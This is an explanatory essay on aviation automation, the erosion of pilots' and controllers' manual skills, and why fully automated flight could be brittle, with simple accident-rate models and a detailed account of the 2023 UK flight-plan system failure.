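# Why Fully Automated Aviation Could Be More Brittle Than Human-Operated Aviation, and How the Decay of Manual Skills Bears on It

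## How flying and air traffic control are automated today

Aviation automation is the use of machines for work that pilots, air traffic controllers and airline planners once did themselves. It goes back to 1912, when the Sperry Corporation introduced gyroscopes that kept an aircraft straight and level without constant attention from the pilot, according to *Searching for human-machine teaming best practices*, a 2025 interview from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers. Today, computers steer an airliner for most of its flight, while computers on the ground track it and predict conflicts with other traffic. People set the goals for this equipment, monitor it, talk to one another by radio and take over when it fails. A typical flight from New York to Los Angeles shows how people and machines divide the work.

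### Before departure

Some hours before takeoff, an airline dispatcher, who plans flights and follows them from the ground, chooses a route using software that compares winds, weather and fuel burn. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), the dispatcher and the captain of a US domestic flight share responsibility for planning the flight and deciding whether to release or delay it. The airline then files a flight plan, a message in a standard format that lists the aircraft, its route, its speed and its requested altitude.

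The plan goes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. FAA staff at a national command center compare expected traffic with what airports and airspace can handle. Their planning affects when the aircraft leaves the gate, and weather hundreds of miles away can change that time, as the FAA's *The Air Up There Podcast* explains.

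In the cockpit, the pilots load the same route into the flight management computer, which stores it as a series of named points, works out efficient speeds and altitudes, and calculates where the descent should begin. The computer also feeds a map display that shows the aircraft's position along the route. Meanwhile, controllers check the filed plan, clear the aircraft to push back and line it up with other departures, a sequence that the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes.

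### Takeoff and climb

The tower controller clears the flight for takeoff by voice, and a pilot repeats the clearance so the controller can catch any mistake. On the New York departure that Airways magazine traced, the crew turns right after takeoff and switches to a departure controller, who gives them headings until they reach the point where their route west begins.

Airline crews split their duties between a pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path, and a pilot monitoring, who checks that path, usually works the radio and steps in if something is going wrong. The pilot flying normally takes off by hand and switches on the autopilot during the climb. Pilots fly by hand for only a small part of total flight time, usually during takeoff and landing, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA's guidance to airlines on controlling an aircraft's path and speed.

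The autopilot controls pitch (nose up or down), roll (banking left or right) and sometimes yaw (nose left or right). It compares a target, such as an altitude of 35,000 feet, with what the sensors measure, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust in the same way to hold a speed or a rate of climb. The targets can come from the flight management computer, which guides the aircraft along a stored route, or from the pilots, who set a heading, speed or altitude on a panel.

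A mode is the setting that determines what the automation controls at a given moment. In one mode the autopilot holds an altitude, and in another it holds a rate of descent regardless of altitude. Some modes change automatically, for instance when a climbing aircraft levels off at its target altitude. For this reason, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system*, the US design rule for this equipment, requires manufacturers to display the current mode to both pilots, and the position of a switch does not count as that display.

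The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. It typically draws a pair of bars on the main instrument screen, and a pilot who keeps the aircraft aligned with them follows the path the computers have calculated. Pilots use it to fly by hand or to check the autopilot, as the FAA's *Criteria for Operational Approval of Auto Flight Guidance Systems* (1997) describes. The autopilot, autothrottle and flight director switch on and off separately, so "flying by hand" covers several tasks. A pilot may steer by following the flight director while the autothrottle controls speed. With all three off, the pilot must work out the path, attitude and thrust from the basic instruments. Pilots call this raw-data flying.

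A warning system monitors the engines, hydraulics, electrical supply and other equipment, and alerts the crew with sounds, lights and messages ranked by urgency. Separate systems warn of terrain ahead, airspeed too low to keep flying, and other aircraft on a collision course.

On many modern airliners, computers also link the pilot's controls to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail, even when the autopilot is off. The FAA distinguishes the autopilot, which pilots may switch off at will, from the primary flight controls, which they normally cannot switch off. Some of these control computers limit what a pilot can do. The National Research Council noted that pilots of the Airbus A320 can override its protection against extreme maneuvers only by turning off certain flight control computers, whereas pilots of the Boeing 777 can push through the limits.

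### Cruise

As the aircraft climbs, responsibility for it passes to a center that handles high-altitude traffic. Each center divides its airspace into sectors, and each sector has one or two controllers and its own radio frequency. When the flight crosses into another sector, the controller hands it off to the next sector's controller, who takes over keeping it apart from other aircraft, and the crew changes frequency. According to NASA's *How Air Traffic Control Works*, a crew flying from San Francisco to Washington may talk to more than twenty controllers.

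Controllers track aircraft mainly by radar. A ground station sends a signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with an identifying code and the aircraft's altitude. Many aircraft also broadcast their satellite-derived position. In US centers, a computer system called ERAM combines this information with filed flight plans (FAA, *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)*). The controller sees each aircraft as a symbol on a screen, with its call sign, altitude and speed beside it.

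ERAM also uses flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and radar tracks to predict each aircraft's path, and alerts the controller when two aircraft are likely to come too close. At these altitudes, aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The controller can test a solution on the screen, such as a new altitude, to see whether it would create another conflict, but the controller still decides what to do. The FAA tells controllers in Chapter 13 of their rulebook, *Decision Support Tools*, to evaluate each alert and take appropriate action as early as practical.

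The controller usually gives the resulting instruction by voice over the radio. The pilots repeat it, then enter the new altitude on the autopilot's panel. The controller and pilots thus relay the change from the computer that calculated it to the autopilot. In some airspace, controllers can send certain instructions as text over a data link instead of by voice.

ERAM runs on two identical channels, so one can fail without stopping the service, but a wider failure can still cut off radar or flight data. Controllers may then use the remaining electronic flight data to keep track of traffic while their facility switches to other automation or to non-radar procedures. Without radar, they separate aircraft using pilots' position reports and estimated times, and leave much larger gaps. Continuing to operate after losing equipment or automation, usually with less capacity or fewer protections,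 is called operating in a degraded mode.

### Descent and landing

The flight management computer shows the crew where to start descending, and the autopilot can follow the calculated path. Near Los Angeles, the flight passes to controllers who specialize in the airspace around busy airports. Each typically handles between 5 and 15 aircraft at a time, and the minimum sideways separation drops to 3 nautical miles. Arrivals and departures cross here, so the controllers frequently instruct crews to change speed, heading and altitude to fit the aircraft into a single line for the runway.

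Terminal controllers use a different system, STARS, which tracks aircraft and warns of conflicts and of flights too close to the ground. Controllers also use it to put arrivals in sequence and steer them with headings, among other tasks, according to the FAA's *Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)*. In late 2025 the FAA asked suppliers for information on a single platform to replace both ERAM and STARS, according to AVweb's *FAA Searches for Air Traffic Automation Platform*.

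On the final approach, the pilots extend the flaps and landing gear, and the tower controller clears them to land. The pilot flying usually disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand. If the aircraft and runway have the right equipment, the autopilot can land the aircraft, and crews rely on this in thick fog. They choose when to use it and watch it closely, ready to break off the approach. After landing, a pilot steers the aircraft to the gate, following a ground controller's instructions.

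### When the autopilot drops out

The simplest case of falling back to manual flying is an autopilot that switches itself off in cruise. This can happen because of a fault in the units that measure airspeed or attitude, a low-speed warning, a jammed control surface or a failure inside the autopilot, according to *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect*, a guide for flight crews. US design rules require the disconnection to trigger a warning that both pilots can see and hear and cannot confuse with any other in the cockpit.

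The pilot flying takes the controls, keeps the wings level and holds the altitude with small corrections. If the flight director still works, the pilot can follow its bars. If not, the pilot uses the basic instruments to judge what pitch and thrust will hold the speed. The pilot monitoring reads the failure message, works through the checklist and tells the controller. At most cruising altitudes, controllers separate aircraft vertically by only 1,000 feet, and flying there normally requires a working automatic altitude-hold system, so the controller may have to move the flight lower or clear more room around it. The passengers may notice nothing, and by the guide's standards the event should not be an emergency.

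The pilots in this example are a manual backup, meaning people who can do an automated task by hand when the automation fails. Designers of current airliners count on them. Under the US rule, an autopilot malfunction must not create a hazardous deviation in the flight path, assuming the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time". Recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The FAA also expects airline pilots to be able to fly by hand at any time, for the whole flight if necessary.

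### Supervised automation and full automation

Engineers often describe automation on a scale. The National Research Council used a ten-level scale devised by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At the first level, the computer offers no help. At the fourth, it suggests one course of action. At the fifth, it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At the tenth, it decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

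A single level of automation does not describe a whole job well, because software can do most of one part of the work and little of another. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998) therefore separates gathering information from choosing and carrying out actions. For example, computers collect and combine nearly all the data on a controller's screen, while the controller still chooses the instructions. The report also proposes lower levels of automation for decisions with more uncertain results. Handing a flight to the next controller has predictable consequences, but the result of an instruction to an aircraft is less certain because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply.

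An operation is fully automated when no human is expected to take over in time if the automation fails. In a supervised operation, software may do almost all the work, but a person watches it and can step in. An airliner that flies on autopilot from just after takeoff to touchdown is still supervised, because two pilots are there to intervene. So is an aircraft with an empty cockpit, if a pilot on the ground is supposed to catch its failures.

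A system is brittle if it works well in the conditions its designers planned for but fails suddenly and badly outside them. A reliable system can still be brittle. For example, an automatic landing system might follow a runway's radio beam accurately in thousands of landings but have no other way to find the runway if the beam disappeared.

### Who holds responsibility

Pilots and controllers remain responsible for the work that automation does for them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, as of June 2026, the captain is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. The FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar*, from the same controllers' rulebook, says that the equipment "does not relieve the controller of the responsibility" for keeping aircraft apart.

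US airlines must also carry at least two pilots under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), and Europe has the same minimum for large airliners. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has studied whether one pilot could fly alone during cruise while the other rests. It concluded that researchers could not sufficiently show this to be equally safe with current cockpits. Manufacturers continue to propose the idea. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined a campaign by pilots' unions against it, as it announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

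## The argument that full automation is more brittle

Airliner designers count on pilots to take over because automation sometimes fails. The argument that full automation would make aviation more brittle starts from that dependence and has four steps:

1. Designers automate the situations they can foresee, and some situations lie outside that set.
2. Those situations fall to people.
3. People who rarely do a task by hand get worse at it.
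4. Better automation therefore comes with a weaker backup, and full automation comes with no backup at all.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic statement of the first three steps. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. The fourth step depends on numbers as much as on psychology.

### What designers leave out

Bainbridge argued against engineers who wanted systems to do without operators because operators make mistakes. She replied that designers make mistakes too, and that these cause trouble in operation. A designer who tries to remove the operator also still leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and designers may give little thought to helping anyone do them.

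The National Research Council started from the same premise when it studied air traffic control for the FAA in the 1990s. Its example of an event that no analyst would have predicted was a construction worker cutting the power to a New York radar facility with a backhoe.

Software can fail in ways that are just as hard to predict. In June 1994, an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse during a simulated engine failure. By the Council's account, the autopilot was leveling off at a chosen altitude by following a table of climb rates it had calculated when the maneuver began. It kept following the table as though both engines still gave full power, so the nose pitched up steeply, and the aircraft lost speed and went out of control.

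Testing cannot show that software will handle every situation. If a metal part holds under a light load and a heavy one, engineers can assume it will hold under the loads in between. But software may work in two nearly identical situations and fail in a third that lies between them. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish how reliable such software is, because the testing would take too long. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10 million flights, testers would need about 30 million flights without a failure, and a change to the software could mean starting again.

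None of this shows that people would do better. Pilots have not foreseen the unforeseen event either, so the argument also depends on people improvising better than machines. The Council made that claim cautiously in 1997, writing that humans "are thought to be more flexible, adaptable, and creative than automation". The pilots aboard the A330 did not save it. Designers also do not have to foresee every cause of trouble, because software that responds to an effect, such as falling airspeed, can work whatever the cause. A few well-chosen responses may therefore cover many causes that nobody listed.

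### What happens at the boundary

Even rare gaps matter if the system is brittle and collapses when it meets one. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), David Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, a system's ability to extend its capacity when surprised by finding new resources or changing priorities. His example is an emergency room that reorganizes after a mass casualty event.

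Air traffic control adapts in a similar way in a degraded mode. The National Research Council noted that the people running it then reduce the number of aircraft in the air.

Woods argues that every system has limits, because its resources are finite and its surroundings change, and that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realize. Workers hide this brittleness by anticipating trouble and filling gaps. Managers who do not see this work can cut the resources that make it possible. In aviation, then, software could perform every listed duty of a pilot or controller and still omit part of what that person does.

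Woods says in the lecture abstract *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* that he has pointed to this problem since 1987. Others have replied that the next advance in AI or control theory will remove it. Woods answers with continuing examples of collapse, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and a failure of the Texas energy system.

These examples support a narrower conclusion than the argument needs. Many people worked in both systems, and Woods attributes the Columbia accident partly to an organization that explained away evidence under pressure to keep flying, so systems that rely on people can be brittle too. Machines may also be able to stretch, since Woods cites a flight control algorithm he helped develop as a way to increase graceful extensibility. His evidence comes from case studies, which can show how systems collapse but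 not how often. Even if every system has a boundary, a machine's could lie well beyond a pilot's.

### Why the person taking over is badly placed

Bainbridge argues that an operator who takes over from automation needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to find the fault. An experienced operator brings the process smoothly to its new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An operator who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced in this way. When the process swings, that person cannot easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or the last correction was too large.

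Diagnosis also depends on a mental picture of the current situation, which takes time to build. Bainbridge reported that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. An operator who must take over immediately doesn't have that time. The automation may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it until it no longer could. Because a takeover usually happens when something is already wrong, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but probably has neither.

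Many industrial processes can simply shut down. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and she gave an aircraft in flight as an example where it is not.

Good design can reduce some of these difficulties. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, so that people notice in time. She also doubted that anyone could watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour, but in experiments that the National Research Council reviewed in 1997, people detected automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. They did worse when they also had manual work to do.

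Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle a process that can fail within seconds and without warning. Her second step therefore applies to failures that are slow enough to hand over to a person but so unusual that no designer provided for them.

### How better automation weakens the backup

Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation of operators would not have. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

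The National Research Council described how the loss of manual skill can reinforce itself. People who trust the automation use it more and practice less, so their skill falls relative to the automation, which gives them more reason to rely on it. At United Airlines, an unexpectedly high number of DC-10 first officers failed their training to become captains on the less automated Boeing 727. Failures fell after the airline advised later candidates to fly more by hand before the training.

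This was suggestive, but the Council found no objective evidence in 1997 that prolonged use of automation reduced the manual performance of pilots or controllers. A year later it wrote that there was "little doubt" that most skills decline with disuse, though nobody knew how much controllers' skills would decline. It also described a case in which automation might help overall. If software predicts conflicts, controllers may get worse at projecting flight paths in their heads but better at resolving conflicts, because they see the conflicts more clearly.

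Human skill depends on how much practice an organization pays for, as well as on forgetting. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. Human skill adds less while a better checker is working, so the organization spends less on maintaining that skill. In the paper's numerical illustration, an organization with a highly informative checker detected 99.3 percent of errors in normal operation, compared with 86.8 percent for one with a weaker checker. At the moment the checker failed, detection fell to 21.5 percent in the first organization and 75.0 percent in the second.

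The organization in this model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because the better checker lowers its expected costs overall. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods as people regain their skills, but that would be too late for an aircraft that needs rescuing in minutes. The model is about checking work, not flying, and its figures illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements.

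*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) distinguishes an automated system's capability, which is how well it performs when it works, from its reliability, which is how often it works. An autopilot that flies more smoothly is more capable, but only one that drops out less often means pilots have to take over less often. In the paper's model, workers build skill best alongside a system that usually works and occasionally fails, because a system that never fails gives them no reason to stay ready.

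One objection to the third step is that airlines can give pilots the missing practice. Bainbridge proposed short periods of manual control in each shift, or simulator sessions where that is impractical. With such practice, skill decay would not be inevitable. But nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than set responses. Skills may also decay unevenly. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study in which airline pilots kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

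### A simple model of the accident rate

Whether a weaker backup makes flying more dangerous depends on how much the automation has improved. A short formula shows the trade:

accident rate = f(1 − r) + h

Here f is the rate per flight of automation failures that need a rescue, r is the chance that people rescue the flight, and h is the rate of accidents that people cause. The term f(1 − r) is therefore the rate per flight of failures in which people don't rescue the flight.

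Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation fails and the crew must take over once in 10,000 flights, and that crews recover 99 times in 100. These failures then cause one accident per million flights. Engineers improve the automation until it fails only once in 100,000 flights, but crews get less practice and now recover only 9 times in 10. The accident rate is still one per million flights, because failures are a tenth as common but each is ten times as likely to cause an accident.

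This cancellation has a limit because the share of failures that crews miss, which starts at 1 percent in the example, can grow at most a hundredfold, to 100 percent. If engineers cut f by more than a factor of 100, uncaught failures become rarer even if crews can no longer catch any.

Removing people sets both r and h to zero, which leaves an accident rate of f. If f stays the same, removing people makes flying safer when f × r is less than h, which is when people prevent fewer accidents than they cause. The table adds an invented figure for h of 2 accidents per 10 million flights.

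| Invented scenario | Failures needing rescue (f) | Chance of rescue (r) | Uncaught failures per 10 million flights | Accidents people cause per 10 million flights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older automation, practiced crew | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Better automation, unpracticed crew | 1 in 100,000 | 0.90 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Better automation, practiced crew | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
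| Better automation, no crew | 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Far better automation, unpracticed crew | 1 in 10 million | 0.50 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Far better automation, no crew | 1 in 10 million | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The unpracticed crew cancels the benefit of better automation, but flying without that crew would be about eight times as dangerous, so the sensible response is to restore practice. Removing the crew makes flying safer only when the automation is so reliable that crews cause more accidents than they prevent. With the values in the last two rows, that happens when f falls below 1 in 2.5 million. In real aviation, the choice depends on how many flights crews actually save and lose.

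The three quantities in the formula are linked, although the formula treats them as separate. Automation can introduce new kinds of human error, which raises h, or remove old ones, which lowers it. Pilots also do work that nobody counts as a rescue, such as questioning an odd instruction or noticing a smell of smoke. If pilots left and software did not take over that work, some of those events would become failures and f would rise.

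For controllers, r can fall even if their skills do not. The National Research Council's 1998 model of recovery compares the time people need to respond with the time they have. Automation may let aircraft fly closer together, which leaves less time. It may also reduce controllers' skills and their awareness of the traffic, so that they need more time. The Council warned against planning around the median response time, which about half of controllers will exceed.

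### Why two computers are not twice as good

Engineers usually guard against the failure of one computer by adding another. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the chance that both will fail only if the failures are independent, meaning that one computer's failure does not make the other's more likely. In that case, two computers that each fail once in 10,000 flights would both fail on the same flight once in 100 million flights.

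Identical computers often fail together because one cause can disable both, which is called a common-cause failure. Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, distinguish the root cause, which explains why a component failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected several components. Typical coupling factors include the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. For example, two pressure sensors may both miss a dangerous reading because they share a blocked pipe.

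The beta-factor model gives a simple estimate of the effect. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, it assigns a fraction of each component's failure rate, called β, to shared causes and the rest to random failures. If each computer fails with probability q, the chance of losing both is approximately:

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If q is 1 in 10,000 and β is 5 percent, again an invented figure, shared causes disable both computers in 5 of every million flights. Separate random failures of both computers add only about 0.009 per million. The pair therefore fails about once in 200,000 flights, some 500 times as often as we would get by simply multiplying the two failure rates. A third identical computer would hardly help, because the shared causes would disable it as well. To do better, engineers must reduce β by making the backup different.

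Writing different software for each computer helps less than one might expect. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, 27 programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and the researchers ran a million tests on each. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded, with many caveats, that the versions did not fail independently for that problem.

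In this model, a pilot can be a better backup than a second identical computer, even though the pilot fails at the task far more often, because the pilot fails for different reasons. With β at 5 percent, the second computer fails in about 5 percent of the cases in which the first one does, so it rescues about 95 flights in 100. The practiced pilot in the earlier example rescues 99 in 100. If skill decay lowers the pilot's rate to 90 in 100, the second computer becomes the better backup.

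People and computers share some causes of failure too. A blocked airspeed sensor can give false readings to both the autopilot and the pilot, and a power failure can stop the software and darken a controller's screen at the same time. A realistic value of r has to allow for these cases.

A low accident rate can also hide a brittle system when failures share a cause. Two fleets could each average one accident per million flights but fail in different ways. In one, accidents happen singly and from unrelated causes. In the other, every aircraft runs the same software, and nothing goes wrong for years until an unusual date or message triggers the same fault in hundreds of aircraft in one afternoon. The second fleet is far more brittle. It is also harder to rescue, because controllers who could help one aircraft in trouble cannot help hundreds at once. Human crews share training and procedures,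 so they can repeat one another's mistakes, but they vary more than copies of the same software.

### Three situations in which skill decay matters differently

In supervised automation, people are still supposed to take over, so a loss of skill directly lowers r. One remedy is more practice. Another, which the National Research Council recommended in 1998, is to design systems so that recovery does not depend on skills likely to degrade. For instance, after a failure controllers might only have to stop new departures and guide the aircraft already in the air to a landing. They would then have fewer skills to maintain than if they had to handle normal traffic by hand.

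In full automation with no backup, r is zero by design, so lost skill cannot reduce it further. The Council noted in 1997 that skill loss is not an issue once people can no longer revert to manual work. Elevator passengers, for example, do not need to know how to operate the elevator by hand. But an elevator can stop between floors and wait for a technician, whereas an aircraft must keep flying until it lands. Its automation has to land it safely after almost any failure. Some designs for landing without a pilot already attempt this.

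Skill decay is still a problem for full automation if the safety case, the documented argument that an operation is safe enough, depends on a human. An aircraft might have no pilot on board or on the ground and still need a controller to clear other traffic out of its way when its radio fails. A controller who has to do this only once in ten years will be badly out of practice. Critics who say full automation must suffer from skill decay, and supporters who say it cannot, may both be overlooking this dependence.

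The transition between supervised and full automation can be more dangerous than either. If, in the invented example, engineers halved the original failure rate to 1 in 20,000 flights while the crews' chance of a rescue fell from 0.99 to 0.90, accidents would rise from 12 to 52 per 10 million flights. Traffic may also have grown to a level that only automation can handle, so returning to manual control would mean canceling many flights.

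Retraining people after trouble appears is too slow. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, an organization loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. To stay at the required level until then, the organization must start with about 37 percent more skill than it needs.

A careful transition could avoid this dip. The Council recommended introducing new tools gradually and watching the early results closely. Until the automation has proved reliable, airlines could keep crews in practice, and regulators could hold traffic at levels that controllers can manage by hand. Supervised flights would provide much of the proof, because each failure that a crew catches adds to the evidence about f without the loss of an aircraft. This requires crews to keep their skills even as they need them less and less.

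## When ground systems fail: Britain in 2023 and the United States in 2026

Two large failures show how much traffic people can handle when the computers and networks behind air traffic control stop working. On August 28, 2023, a software fault in Britain cut the number of flight plans that staff could process to less than a tenth of normal. On November 13, 2026, a fault in a telecommunications network led the FAA to hold departures across the United States for almost five hours. Neither failure caused an accident, but each disrupted hundreds of thousands of passengers' trips. Skill decay played little part in either. The controllers knew their jobs but had too few staff or too little working equipment for the usual traffic, so the authorities reduced it.

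### How one flight plan stopped two computers

Airlines that fly through UK airspace file flight plans, which go first to Eurocontrol, an international organization that manages the flow of air traffic across Europe. Eurocontrol's computers convert each plan to a standard European format, add extra waypoints (named points along the route) and send the result to every country on the way. In Britain the plan reaches a processor at the Swanwick control center, in southern England. The processor picks out the UK part of the route and translates it again, because the older system that supplies the controllers' screens predates the European format.

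At 08:32 on a public holiday, the processor received an airline's valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. An independent panel reconstructed what followed in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The CAA is Britain's aviation regulator, and NATS is the company that runs air traffic control over the UK. The software found the waypoint where the flight would enter UK airspace, APSOV, and began searching for the point where it would leave.

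The software rejected the first candidate, SITET, because Eurocontrol's computers had added that waypoint and it did not appear in the airline's original plan. It rejected the next, ETRAT, for the same reason. The third was Deauville, in northern France, code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there the code stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours earlier. The software matched the letters and accepted the waypoint. In the processor's data, the flight now left UK airspace well before it entered.

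The processor could not resolve this contradiction. It disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup processor took over, received the same plan, made the same match and disconnected too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

The two processors had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in separate rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. This was a common-cause failure. In the beta-factor model, a fault in shared software has a β of 1, because any input that stops the first computer also stops the second. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly there to guard against hardware faults. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the system should not have passed the backup a flight plan that had just disabled the primary.

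The failure was foreseeable. The industry knows that more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another. NATS had specified how the software should treat duplicates, but the coding was more complex than expected and the manufacturer left that logic out. In its own investigation, NATS argued that the failure required a combination of six attributes in one flight, which testers could hardly have predicted. The panel replied that it would have expected the manufacturer and NATS to test the function that NATS had specified. The panel's argument is more convincing, because testers only had to check a written requirement, not imagine the flight from Los Angeles.

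By that morning the processor had handled more than 15 million plans since 2018 without delaying a flight. Under the rule behind Butler and Finelli's figures, a claim of less than one failure in a given number of plans requires about three times that number without a failure. The record therefore supports a claim of less than one failure in 5 million plans, provided that future plans resemble past ones. At roughly 3 million plans a year, it doesn't rule out a shutdown every 20 months.

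### Why the repair took six hours

Restarting the processors did not help. The message switch that fed them kept each plan in its queue until a processor confirmed receipt, and neither had. Each time engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the same plan again and the processor shut down again. Every component was working as designed, but none could set aside a plan that kept failing.

Diagnosing the fault depended on the engineers' knowledge of their own system, which is another kind of manual backup. The engineers on site each knew a little about 50 or 60 systems. A specialist on call at home tried to fix the fault remotely, then took an hour and a half to reach Swanwick. The team waited more than three hours before calling a design expert, who did not recognize the fault message. NATS asked the manufacturer for help more than four hours after the failure began. The manufacturer's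 engineers estimated that they then found the solution within 30 minutes, which was to move the bad plan into a separate queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:32.

NATS calculated that keeping a specialist on site at all times would take 102 more engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. It also doubted that they would stay expert, because its specialists learn the systems by working on projects, and people who mainly wait for faults would not get that experience. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators, and it evidently extends to the people who repair the automation. The CAA panel recommended matching specialist cover to demand, for instance in the busy summer months. It also reported that the staff who understand the present systems will have retired by 2030, when NATS now plans to replace those systems, having earlier aimed to do so by 2015.

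### What seven terminals could handle

While the processors were down, staff could type flight plans directly into the older system. Swanwick had seven terminals for this. NATS had based that number, and the number of staff trained to use the terminals, on the need to correct the few plans that the processor rejects on a normal day. Its other main center, at Prestwick in Scotland, also had terminals, but staff there used them for minor edits and had not been trained to enter full plans.

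The processor typically handles 700 to 800 flight plans an hour at busy times and about 900 at the peak. Staff could process about 60 an hour by hand. If 800 plans arrived every hour, the backlog would grow by 740 an hour and pass 4,400 after six hours. Each terminal could handle about one plan every seven minutes, so matching 800 an hour would take more than 90 terminals, each with a trained operator.

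In the late 1990s, according to NATS, its staff processed flight plans mostly by hand. NATS automated most of the job in 2004 and installed the present processor in 2018. As the automation improved, manual capacity shrank to what an ordinary day required. A backup can weaken this way even if nobody loses any skill, because seven typists can process only so many flight plans, however well practiced they are.

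Controllers still had information at first, because the older system stores flight data for the next four hours. But that data goes out of date as aircraft change speed, route and altitude, and someone has to enter each change. Staff therefore used most of their manual capacity to update airborne flights and entered few new ones. NATS estimated that after about two hours there are more changes than people can type, however much data the system has stored.

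NATS first formally contacted Eurocontrol about limits on traffic at 10:43, more than two hours after the failure. The limits tightened as the stored data ran down:

| Start of limit (local time) | Flights per hour, Swanwick airspace | Flights per hour, Prestwick airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| 12:20 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

NATS began to ease the limits at 15:24 and had lifted them all by 18:03. Flow limits assign later takeoff times, so they cannot affect aircraft already in the air. They also cover only departures from the EU, Scandinavia and neighboring regions, so flights from elsewhere could keep coming. Staff identified individual flights, especially priority ones, that could safely leave without waiting for a slot. About 75 percent of the day's planned flights operated.

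### Why safety held while capacity collapsed

The panel found no reports of safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure. One reason is that the software stopped abruptly and set off an alarm, the kind of obvious failure Bainbridge had recommended for automatic systems. A processor that passed on plausible but wrong routes would have been much more dangerous. The failure also did not affect the tools that controllers use minute by minute to keep aircraft apart. NATS runs diverse software in its radio and radar systems, but it had judged the cost of using it for flight plans too high. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic provider that used diverse software for flight plans.

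The stored data then gave staff a couple of hours to act, and cutting the traffic reduced the updates to a number they could type. Once the authorities had stopped most other flights, the manual backup only had to handle those already coming, rather than replace the processor.

Stopping the software was safe for controllers but made the service brittle for everyone else. NATS defended the design by arguing that the software could not tell whether one plan was bad or thousands were. The manufacturer added that losing a plan could corrupt later messages that amended it. After long discussions, the panel still held that the system should have isolated the bad plan, which turned out to be the only one, and carried on. Both positions put safety first, but they differ over how much capacity a designer should give up to protect against an error of unknown extent.

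### What the failure cost, and what a bigger backup would have cost

The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights canceled, about 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 more had shorter delays. Some passengers did not get home until the end of the week. The panel put the cost to airlines at about £65 million and the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

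The panel asked NATS why it did not keep more staff who could enter flight plans by hand. NATS replied that matching 80 percent of the processor's capacity would take about 200 extra staff, rostered around the clock for the seven busiest months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. It added that so much typing would introduce more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. Airlines also change their plans more often during a disruption, which would add to the workload. The panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified a manual backup of this size.

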